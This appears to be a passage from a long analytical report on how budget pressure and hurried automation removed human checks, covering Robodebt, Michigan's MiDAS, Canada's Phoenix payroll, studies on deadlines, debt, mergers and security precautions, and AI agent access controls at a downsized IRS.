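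Cost-cutting played a more direct role at the Treasury than in any of the corporate cases. It was the official reason for bringing in the outsiders, and the order to give them prompt access left officials little time to apply the usual rules. Officials may also have lacked the authority to refuse. Ordinary budget pressure was not the problem, since the Treasury still had staff who knew how to set up a read-only account and had prepared safeguards for the engineer.

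## Did automation brought in to cut spending lose its human review?

The US Treasury gave new people access to its systems to save money. Other governments have tried to save money by having software make decisions that staff used to make. Those staff also served as a check, because someone who works out a claim by hand may notice that the answer makes no sense. The best-documented attempts are Australia's scheme for recovering welfare debts, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud and Canada's federal payroll. All three used ordinary programmed rules rather than the kind of AI that agencies buy today, and all three ended badly, which limits what we can conclude from them.

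### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office holds the total that each employer paid them over the year. If the yearly total is higher than the sum of the fortnightly reports, the person may have hidden some income, or they may have earned the difference in months when they weren't claiming.

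Before the scheme, staff at the Department of Human Services investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year and could ask an employer for payslips to see when the person had done the work. The department thought it could check many more cases with little staff time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, traced the scheme to a budget measure that the social services minister proposed in 2015. The government expected it to save about A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme started as a pilot that year, grew in later budgets and pursued supposed overpayments from as far back as 2010–11. By late 2016 the department was opening about 20,000 cases a week, as many as it had once handled in a year.

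It could do this only by passing the investigation to the claimants. The department wrote to people and asked them to confirm the tax office's figure or correct it online. Anyone who had earned the money at a different time of year had to prove it with payslips or bank statements, which could be six years old. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the documents, the software used income averaging, which divided their yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

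A simplified benefit rule shows what goes wrong. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. Then she loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, when she truthfully reports no income and claims the full benefit.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
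|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None claimed | $500 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | None claimed | $500 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None claimed | $50 |

Her yearly income is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. That is $900 above the threshold, so the software reduces her fortnightly entitlement by $450, to $50. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of $5,850, though she owes nothing.

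Averaging works for people with steady incomes. Under the same rule, someone who earns $400 one fortnight and $600 the next loses $400 of benefit in total, and averaging gives the same total. It can also favour the claimant. Someone who earns nothing and then $200 should lose $50, but the average is $100, so the software would deduct nothing. The large false debts arise when people's incomes vary widely or they claim for only part of the year, as casual and seasonal workers often do.

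A clerk with one payslip would have seen the mistake in the example, but a clerk who averaged the woman's income would also have got $5,850. The department's staff had sometimes used averaging as a last resort before the scheme began. Removing staff therefore explains only part of the failure. The law required the department to use what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging without other evidence was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it.

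Officials had several chances to discover this. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in an Australian law journal, gives the sequence. In June 2014 the Department of Human Services described the scheme in an internal minute that did not mention the law as an obstacle. In October it described the idea to the Department of Social Services, which asked for legal advice and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Holmes found no evidence that anyone told the Department of Human Services at the time. In January 2015 a brief to the human services minister, Marise Payne, mentioned that the law might need to change.

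The government went ahead with the proposal unchanged. Holmes concluded that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal no longer mentioned the legal problem. Morrison rejected this finding. In 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had the draft finalised.

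In Sweden, Maria Ågren signed a document that waived vetting, but nobody signed anything similar in Australia. One department there had the answer on whether the scheme was legal and did not share it, and later officials avoided asking for a final answer. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes criticised the rushed implementation, the lack of interest in legality and the lengths to which public servants went to please ministers "on a quest for savings". She also found that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the lack of a legal basis. Time and budget pressures were both present, but neither explains the concealment.

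Some human review survived, because claimants could still appeal after the department had issued a debt. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued until 2019 despite several official inquiries and numerous rulings by the appeals tribunal's lower tier against averaging. The lower tier's decisions were not public and applied only to the individual case, and the department did not appeal to a higher tier, where a ruling might have bound it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

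The department had raised debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Federal Court put these debts at about A$1.76 billion, and people had already paid about A$751 million of that. The government refunded the payments, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in a settlement that the court approved in 2021.

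That settlement came before the Royal Commission's discoveries. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of about A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. The original debts and the two settlements add up to about that figure, so it probably includes A$1.76 billion that people never owed, which would make the true loss smaller. The government also never made the savings it expected. Compensation could have reduced recipients' current benefits if counted as income, but AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that the government planned a law to prevent this.

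Money is a poor measure of the harm, because some of the people who received debt notices killed themselves. Their mothers gave evidence to the Commission. *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarises the Commission's recommendations. They include more review and oversight of automated decisions, and a requirement that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include the legal advice.

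### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated findings of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two disagreed, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

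MiDAS was designed to run without human oversight, the news site Bridge Michigan reported, and no employee had to look at the case at any point. The agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its workforce, around the time of the launch, so fewer people were available to review cases.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 fraud cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. The agency's director was still citing that figure seven years later in a letter to the state's auditors, *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (Dale, 2023). But the figure applies only to findings that the computer made by itself, as the Associated Press (2017) noted, and only to the first 22,427 of those that the agency rechecked.

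The agency finished its review in August 2017, and the final figures are more informative because they separate two kinds of case:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

This is the closest thing to a comparison group in any of the three countries. The findings came from the same agency over the same 22 months, and those that involved staff were wrong about half as often. The cases weren't assigned at random, so they may have differed in other ways. For example, staff may have dealt with the more obvious frauds, which would make them look more accurate than they were. Even so, a 44% error rate is terrible for a process that accuses people of a crime, so involving staff was far from sufficient.

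Part of the reason seems to be a rule much like Robodebt's. In May 2017, partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 6,872 (47.5%) of a later batch of 14,454 cases. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter. If a worker earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, is laid off and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, averaging spreads her $7,800 over 13 weeks. She then appears to have been working for $600 a week while she claimed.

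The US Labor Department later disallowed the practice. Averaging accounts for about 4,950 of the reversals. Without those, the share reversed in that batch would have been about 13%. A reviewer catches an error like this only by questioning the rule, and an employee with a pile of cases is unlikely to question a rule from head office.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many employers were reluctant to do, so some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. The reversal rates therefore measure how often the agency lacked evidence for its accusations. That is still a serious fault, because the agency had already taken people's money because of those accusations.

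Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. It had also agreed to wide reforms that year to settle a federal lawsuit. In 2022, after the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The state then hired Deloitte for $78 million to replace MiDAS.

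### Canada's Phoenix payroll

For decades before the Canadian government introduced its Phoenix payroll system, departments employed pay advisors who processed pay, answered employees' questions and fixed errors. In 2009 the government decided to replace its 40-year-old pay software and move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, is the main account of what followed. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely by replacing about 1,200 advisor positions with 550 positions at Miramichi, 460 of them for advisors.

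The software had a budget of C$155 million. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, told the responsible department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, that the system would cost C$274 million. The department did not consider asking for more money. The three executives in charge worked with IBM to shrink the project until it fit the budget.

The executives removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions, including retroactive pay, which employees receive, for example, after temporarily standing in for a manager. They postponed these functions until all 101 departments and agencies were using the system. They also dropped some tests, assigned fewer people to the project and cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. A longer gap would have given them a chance to learn from the first launch before the second.

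The auditors sampled 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The department never tested the system as a whole. It had planned a pilot in one department, but in June 2015 the executives cancelled it because Phoenix had major defects and there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. Eight months later they launched Phoenix across 34 departments and agencies.

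The department also knew that outsiders or staff might gain unauthorised access to information in Phoenix, and it did not expect to fix this until December 2016, months after launch. An early assessment had found four high privacy risks, but the department never completed the final assessment. Canada's Privacy Commissioner later reported many breaches of employees' information in Phoenix. The auditors don't trace those breaches to the gaps in the assessment, but an investigator would check those gaps first.

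The department also hired a firm to judge whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives approved the interview questions and the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The firm concluded that Phoenix was ready despite listing serious problems. The department's internal auditors had intended to audit the project four times but never did. A different part of government hired a second firm, Gartner, which recommended starting with a few simpler departments and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider its report before the launch.

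Budget cuts also made it harder to delay Phoenix. In a January 2016 briefing to senior civil servants, officials listed a lack of money and pay advisors to keep the old system running among the risks of delay. The government had cut the advisors' jobs on the assumption that Phoenix would work, so it had too few people to run the old system if Phoenix was late or to correct mistakes if it failed.

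Before the changes, an advisor handled an average of 184 employees' files. The department expected that to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 each advisor there was managing about 150, partly because many experienced advisors hadn't moved. At that rate, which the department knew about, the centre's 460 advisors could handle 69,000 files. The centre already had 92,000, and the department was about to give it another 92,000, so its advisors could handle well under half of the planned load.

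In April 2017, 51% of employees had a pay error, compared with 30% a year earlier. The first 34 departments were already using Phoenix by the earlier date, so the 30% isn't a true baseline. By June 2017, 494,500 requests to correct or change pay were outstanding. Departments still had to review and authorise each payment, but reviewers who found an error needed someone who could correct it.

iNFOnews' *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025), a Canadian Press report, quotes a senior official's estimate for processing the backlog of errors, against C$309 million to create the system. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* lists C$937.5 million for that year alone. About C$166 million of this paid for regular pay work that any system would need. The remaining C$771 million is 11 times the yearly saving that the government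 had expected, and it leaves out damages and the cost of a replacement.

Public Services and Procurement Canada reported in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) that 206,000 transactions were waiting in March 2026, 65% below the January 2018 peak, though 92,000 of them were over a year old. Future costs may be harder to follow. In *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, the Public Service Alliance of Canada objected this autumn to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop publishing them.

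Budget pressure clearly removed checks at Phoenix, because the auditors could trace the cuts from IBM's price to the missing functions and tests. It is less clear whether money was the root cause. The *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018) says the audit showed how the project failed but could not explain why nobody stopped it. Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study commissioned by the government, blamed officials for underestimating the complexity of a payroll with more than 80,000 rules. A bigger budget might have bought more testing, but executives who misjudged the task might have misjudged the test results too. Goss Gilroy advised governments to have enough skilled staff before a launch and not to expect savings until well after it.

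### Automation that kept its reviewers

None of these sources describes a benefit or tax system that was introduced to save money, kept human reviewers from the start and was shown to work over several years. The nearest case is Michigan's unemployment agency after it restored human review. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news outlet of a free-market think tank, reported state auditors' figures for January 2020 to December 2022, when fraud against unemployment programmes was surging. The agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after a manual review. So a large agency can manually review hundreds of thousands of cases, even in an emergency.

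That doesn't show how accurate the reviewers were, and review delayed payments. The agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had paid nothing on nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest claimants were also waiting for money. Other states had avoided such delays early in the pandemic by paying on the applicant's word, and lost billions to fraud. The agency also closed many other investigations partly by using rules in MiDAS, so software still settled some cases.

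In a more recent example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud among requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The model is meant to save money, and a staff member makes the final decision on each request. The department's own analysis, released in 2024 after a freedom-of-information request, found that the model flagged people of some ages and nationalities more than others. Staff can prevent a wrong refusal, but they don't choose which requests the model flags, and a flagged person may still wait longer for the money.

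Canada is also trying again, with plans to replace Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce starting in 2027. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* lists having "reduced capacity too early" among the department's mistakes. This time the department plans largely the same checks that the Phoenix executives cancelled or ignored: a pilot with three organisations, a comparison of pay from the old and new systems over several pay periods, and a way to return to the old system.

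The federal government hasn't yet used Dayforce to pay anyone, so the system doesn't count as a success. The old pressure to save money is also back. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system*, in January 2026 the department shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems at once. The auditors found the project well managed so far but warned that the shorter schedule could create new risks.

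### How much can three famous failures prove?

Governments hold inquiries into scandals, so nearly all well-documented automations are ones that went wrong. Suppose governments launch 200 systems to save money, and half of them drop human review. Five of the 100 without review end in scandal, as does one of the 100 that kept it. Dropping review makes a scandal five times as likely, but 95 of the 100 systems without it cause none. Someone who read only the six inquiry reports would find that five of the systems had no human review, and might wrongly conclude that dropping it usually ends in disaster. Measuring the risk also requires counting the 194 little-known systems that caused no scandal.

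The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a harmful system may never become a scandal. Robodebt produced false debts for four years, even though tribunal members kept rejecting them. A smaller scheme with the same flaw might never have attracted an inquiry. We therefore can't tell from these three cases how often cost-cutting automation loses its human review, or how often harm follows when it does.

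These cases are better evidence of how the harm happens than of how often it happens. Averaging a seasonal worker's income gives the wrong answer regardless of how the case came to light. Phoenix shows that executives sometimes cut tests to stay within a budget. The Michigan comparison is the least affected by the choice of famous cases. An agency that became notorious for false accusations probably had higher error rates than most, with or without human involvement, but that would not explain why the computer's findings were wrong about twice as often as those that involved staff.

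## Is the harm done by hurry, by lack of money, or by change itself?

Phoenix had too little time and too little money, and it changed how an entire government paid its staff. Any of the three could have caused the failure, and the causes are just as hard to separate in most of the other cases. Telework in 2020 combined hurry with an enormous change, and the Swedish Transport Agency had a savings plan, a new supplier and a tight deadline. To separate the causes, we need settings where one is present and the others are mostly absent. Economists have found settings that come close, though none is a crisis-driven rollout and only one involves security breaches.

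### Hurry with money to spend

Most US federal agencies have to spend their budget by the end of the fiscal year or return what is left. They worry that Congress will give them less next time if they return money. The last week of the fiscal year therefore puts officials under time pressure without a shortage of money.

The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney used this deadline to study hurried purchases. They examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, according to *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Agencies spent 8.7% of their contract money in the last week of the year, compared with 1.9% in a normal week.

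Liebman and Mahoney then looked at 686 major IT projects worth $130 billion, which the agencies' chief information officers had rated for quality. Chicago Booth Review (2013) reports that projects from the last week were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the median of the other projects. These figures make sense as odds rather than probabilities, because about half of the other projects are below their own median, and 5.6 times 50% is 280%. If an ordinary project has even odds of a below-median score, a last-week project has odds between 2.2 to 1 and 5.6 to 1, or a chance of about 69% to 85%.

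Since 1992 the Justice Department has been allowed to carry over unspent money, up to 4% of its annual budget, for IT and related projects. It did only 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the year, but 9.3% of its other spending, which the permission did not cover. The department therefore rushed like other agencies where the deadline applied. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because the department had only one last-week IT project, which had the best rating of its 15 IT projects.

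These results suggest that a deadline alone can lead to worse technology projects, even when there is enough money. Hurry could do this by giving officials less time to write the requirements and compare suppliers, or by leading them to buy things in September that they would have turned down in March. Liebman and Mahoney emphasise the second explanation, which applies less to emergencies, since a state that rushed out an unemployment portal in 2020 was not trying to use up its budget. The ratings also don't measure security, since a chief information officer can rate a project highly even if its administrator page is open to the internet.

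On the other hand, officials know a year ahead when the budget will expire, and they still bought worse projects at the end. An emergency gives them much less warning. Liebman and Mahoney also used a model to estimate that letting agencies keep unspent money for three more months would bring 90% of the benefit of a full rollover. If they are right, a short extension can remove most of the harm that a deadline does. But a rollover would also give Congress less control over the money, and officials could put off decisions.

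### Too little money

There is good evidence about lack of money from another field, workplace safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the injury records of about 25,000 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day.

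Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to later debt. This is evidence against the idea that dangerous workplaces drive their owners into debt, because debt would then rise after the injuries. The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time.

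They therefore turned to three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave companies with such profits more cash. In 2007 and 2008 loans became hard to get, which hurt companies whose existing loans happened to fall due then. Oil prices swung widely during the decade, changing how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

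For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw paired workplaces whose owners were affected with similar workplaces whose owners were not, and compared how their injury rates changed. The same kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, would show whether hurried moves to home working caused incidents.

In all three cases, injuries fell when money came in and rose when it ran short. The tax holiday reduced injuries by about 2.4%. Cohn and Wardlaw scaled their results up to a cash change about three times as large as the actual ones and got changes in injuries of 8.4% to 11.9%. These percentages are relative to the average rate of about four injuries a year per 100 employees, so an 8.4% fall means roughly one fewer injury a year per 300 employees.

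Each comparison has flaws. Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the financial crisis, and the oil comparison rests on 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. But a rival explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three separate events that affected different companies. Cohn and Wardlaw consider lack of money the most likely cause, which seems reasonable. Later research is consistent with this. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), safety got worse for ordinary employees when companies broke the terms of a loan and their creditors pressed them to cut costs.

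Much of the reasoning carries over to computer security. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly, and because serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to show what the money achieved. Both are true of security. Much safety spending also goes on staff time for training, supervision and enforcing rules. Companies don't usually track it, so a cut is easy to miss.

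The size of the effect on workplace injuries probably doesn't apply to security breaches. Forklift injuries are accidents, whereas a criminal looks for the weakest login and may ignore a company too poor to pay a ransom. Employers also have to log injuries by law, but a company can suffer a breach without noticing.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe seems to contradict Cohn and Wardlaw, because it found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations at inspections instead of injuries. A company short of money may cut spending on things that inspectors don't penalise, such as maintenance or supervision. If the same happens with security, an audit of written controls could miss real damage from budget cuts.

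### Change without an emergency

A hospital merger changes who is in charge and which computer systems people use, usually after months of planning. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) studied US mergers and the breaches that hospitals reported to the health department from 2010 to 2022. Hospitals that merge may differ from those that never do, so Clement compares merging hospitals with ones that signed a merger at least two years later. The signing date depends on things like lawyers, regulators and negotiations, so it is close to random. The table shows the probability that a hospital reported a breach in the year before or the year after a merger was signed.

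| Type of breach | Comparison group | Hospitals in a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Insider misconduct, including lost records | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Hacking | 0.52% | 2.60% |
| Hacking, year before signing | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Hacking, year after signing | 0.38% | 1.19% |

The probability of a breach roughly doubled, and hacking accounted for most of the increase. The rise in insider breaches was too small to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for differences between the hospitals, Clement estimated the overall increase at 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 7.

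Joining two computer systems can explain less than half of the extra hacking. It may open gaps because staff move data between systems and hand out new access rights, and some of the software is incompatible. But by the figures in the table, about 60% of the extra hacking came in the year before signing, when the hospitals were still running separate systems.

Clement's main explanation for the early rise is that news of a merger attracts criminals. A hospital that can afford to buy another can probably afford a ransom, and one attack may give access to both. Google searches for the merging hospitals typically grew fastest about 17 months before signing, so the news was out well in advance. The explanation also fits the finding that the rise was statistically clear only among buyers, since the hospital they buy is normally the one that has to switch systems.

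Breaches may also rise because IT staff are busy with the merger, or because a technology chief who expects to lose the job puts off repairs. Outside firms also inspect the hospitals' systems before the deal, which gives criminals more people to impersonate. Lawyers might also press hospitals to report old breaches before signing, which would raise the number of reports without any increase in breaches. Clement thinks this last explanation is unlikely because ransomware, which is hard to hide, makes up more than a third of the early rise.

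This is the closest evidence available on change by itself, but hospitals often merge to cut costs, and staff may be short of time. Clement tested one effect of money by separating out the deals in which the hospital for sale was bankrupt or losing money. Breaches rose by 3.5 percentage points in those deals and by 4.6 points in the others. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that financial trouble made mergers more dangerous. Clement suggests that struggling hospitals may be less attractive to criminals.

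Each of the three causes can therefore probably do harm largely on its own. We can't rank them, because a poor project rating, an injury and a breach aren't directly comparable. Clement's results also affect how we should read the evidence from 2020, when nearly every organisation changed how it worked at the same time and criminals knew it. Reported breaches doubled in Montana, and industries with more jobs that people could do from home had more incidents, but both might have happened even if no organisation had skipped a check.

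### Do the skipped precautions work?

If a precaution does nothing, skipping it can't cause harm. The simplest test is whether organisations with more precautions have fewer incidents, and often they don't. In the outsourcing study, too, hospitals that invested in identity systems had more breaches by outsiders.

Simple comparisons like this mislead because organisations buy security in response to criminal attacks or the risk of them. Similarly, people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to people with bad hearts.

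In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) matched each of 102 US organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not. They then counted how many of the five security functions in a NIST framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) each organisation had a product for.

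| Average number of functions covered | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked in 2019 or 2020 | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 |

The two groups had nearly the same protection before the attacks. Both added more afterwards, but the victims added about twice as much. A researcher who saw only the 2022 figures would find that better-protected organisations had suffered more attacks, and might conclude that security products are useless or even harmful.

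Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to get around this problem with an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021. The law required firms to answer, and 81% did. The survey listed 20 precautions and asked whether the firm had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Even after they adjusted for size, industry and other features that attract criminals, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of having handled an attack.

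To correct for this, Gandal and colleagues needed an instrumental variable, something that led some firms to take more precautions but had no other connection with attacks. Israel's national cyber agency had published security guidance in June 2017, at least two years before the attacks in the survey. Among the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, the 384 that had fully implemented it used an average of 15.8 precautions, and 42% had handled an attack. The others used an average of 14.7 precautions, and 49% had handled an attack.

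So 1.1 more precautions went with seven percentage points fewer attacks, or about six points per precaution. With the same adjustments as before, Gandal and colleagues estimated a reduction of 4.7 points per precaution. The association is now negative rather than positive, so precautions appear to help.

They also looked at six basic precautions: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. For large firms with high revenue that sold online and used cloud services, adopting all six cut the estimated chance of having to handle an attack from 80% to 42%. Organisations relaxed or put off several of these precautions in 2020.

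The 38-point reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. The method also depends on an assumption that is hard to test. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, but a vigilant firm probably also trains its staff well and monitors its suppliers. If those habits prevent attacks, the method wrongly attributes their effect to the 20 precautions. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, since some firms may have adopted the guidance because criminals had already attacked them.

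The survey also counted failed attempts that security staff had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm. The results are therefore a better measure of how often criminals cause trouble than of how often they succeed.

The evidence from American hospitals is less encouraging. Corey Angst and colleagues studied nearly all of them from 2005 to 2013 and found that those with more security systems did not have fewer breaches, according to *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018). Part of the explanation may be the heart medicine problem. Gandal and colleagues describe a study by Kwon and Johnson in which hospitals that invested in security before they had suffered a breach were less likely to have one later.

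A second explanation, from Angst and colleagues, is that some hospitals adopt security only symbolically. They buy a system, perhaps to satisfy a regulator or look responsible, but don't change how people work. Hospitals that did change how people work benefited, though only after some time. Angst told Roddel that any technology has to come with training and new procedures.

The two studies are compatible if a precaution helps only when people use it. An organisation that drops a symbolic check loses little, so some skipped checks are probably harmless. But an organisation that buys a security tool in a hurry and postpones the training may get little protection from it. Also, if a hospital needs a year or two to learn to use a new system, installing it during an emergency will do little to help with that emergency.

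### Layoffs and the people who do the checks

Budget cuts often remove the staff who would have carried out a check. *The Impacts of Layoffs Announcement on Cybersecurity Breaches* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Binghamton University in New York State, sets out four hypotheses about how layoff announcements affect the likelihood and severity of data breaches, but its abstract reports no measured effect. The university's article *Are mass layoffs and data breaches connected?* calls the idea a theory, and IT Brew's *Binghamton team looks for correlation between layoffs and data loss* reported in August 2024 that the team would spend much of the next academic year testing it.

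It is plausible that layoffs raise the rate of security incidents, but a few famous cases of vengeful former employees don't show that they do. Tran told the university that some companies, to be kind, announce layoffs before they end the employees' access. That leaves people who know the systems well with a grievance and a working account, a failure of access control that any company could check for. The team also expects layoffs to provoke outsiders who want to punish the company, and thinks a company can reduce the risk by treating people decently.

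Some researchers have studied staff turnover, which includes people who quit as well as people who lose their jobs. In *Employee Turnover Troubles*, Mohsin, Soh Noume and colleagues (2024) proposed to test whether departures that people see as unfair lead to retaliation, but their abstract gives no results. In *From Departure to Breach*, Liang, Xu and colleagues identified IT employees by job title and found that companies with higher turnover among them were more likely to have a data breach. Hiring replacements did not reduce the risk.

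Liang and colleagues report a correlation between IT staff turnover and breaches, but turnover may not be the cause, because staff may leave after a breach or when a company is in trouble. If turnover does cause breaches, the result about replacements suggests that the main loss is what the departing staff knew about the systems. Revenge is a less likely explanation, since many of them left by choice. Canada's pay centre had a similar problem when many experienced advisors did not move to Miramichi, and the government could not quickly replace their knowledge by filling their posts.

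## Are AI agents deployed under budget pressure getting fewer checks?

An organisation that loses experienced IT staff also loses the people who could set up AI agents safely and monitor them. Several US federal agencies cut staff heavily in 2025 and planned to use more AI afterwards. Auditors have examined some of these agencies, so there is better evidence about government than about companies, which rarely publish such details.

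### What an agent needs, and where the checks sit

An AI agent usually combines a language model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. Suppose a tax office uses one to send reminders about overdue payments. The model generates a request for a list of overdue accounts, and the software runs the search and returns the result. The model uses that result to generate its next request, such as one to send an email. This continues until the model marks the task as finished.

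The agent needs an account to log in with and permissions that determine what the account can do. It also needs tools, in this case the search and the email program. Someone at the tax office has to be answerable for it, because nobody can discipline a program or put it on a witness stand. Each of these needs has its own checks:

| What the agent needs | Check before launch | Check while it runs |
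|---|---|---|
| An account | Create a separate account and record who asked for it | Close it when the task ends |
| Permissions | Allow only the data and actions the task needs | Review them when the task changes |
| Tools | Test what the agent does with them, including on odd cases | Log their use, and have a person approve risky actions |
| An answerable person | Name someone who accepts the risk in writing | Make sure that person still works there and sees the logs |

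An AI agent that uses an employee's account instead of its own gets all of that employee's permissions, and the logs record everything it does under the employee's name.

The tax office could tell the agent not to change payment records, or it could give the agent an account that can only read them. Only the read-only account is access control, because a model may misunderstand or disregard an instruction, but the software will block any attempt to change records from that account.

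### The tax agency after the cuts

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the best-documented case of an agency turning to AI after losing staff. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026) reports that 31,273 people, about 30% of the workforce, left between January 2025 and January 2026. The IRS hired about 2,000 people in the same period, leaving it 28% smaller.

The IT department shrank even more, losing 42% of its staff, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. Of its staff, 29% left the agency and 13% moved to the chief operating officer's staff. About 80% of IRS executives also left, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Executives often accept a system's risks before it goes live.

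TIGTA (2025) reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the cuts and increase tax collection. By October 2026 the tax chief was calling for an "AI-first IRS". The agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had changed little, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026).

But the cuts are not the only reason for the growth in AI. Federal agencies reported more than twice as much AI use in 2024 as in 2023, before the cuts began, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). IRS headcount is in line with historical levels, according to Heckman's *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (2026), but the inspector general is concerned that the cuts happened quickly and took many experienced employees.

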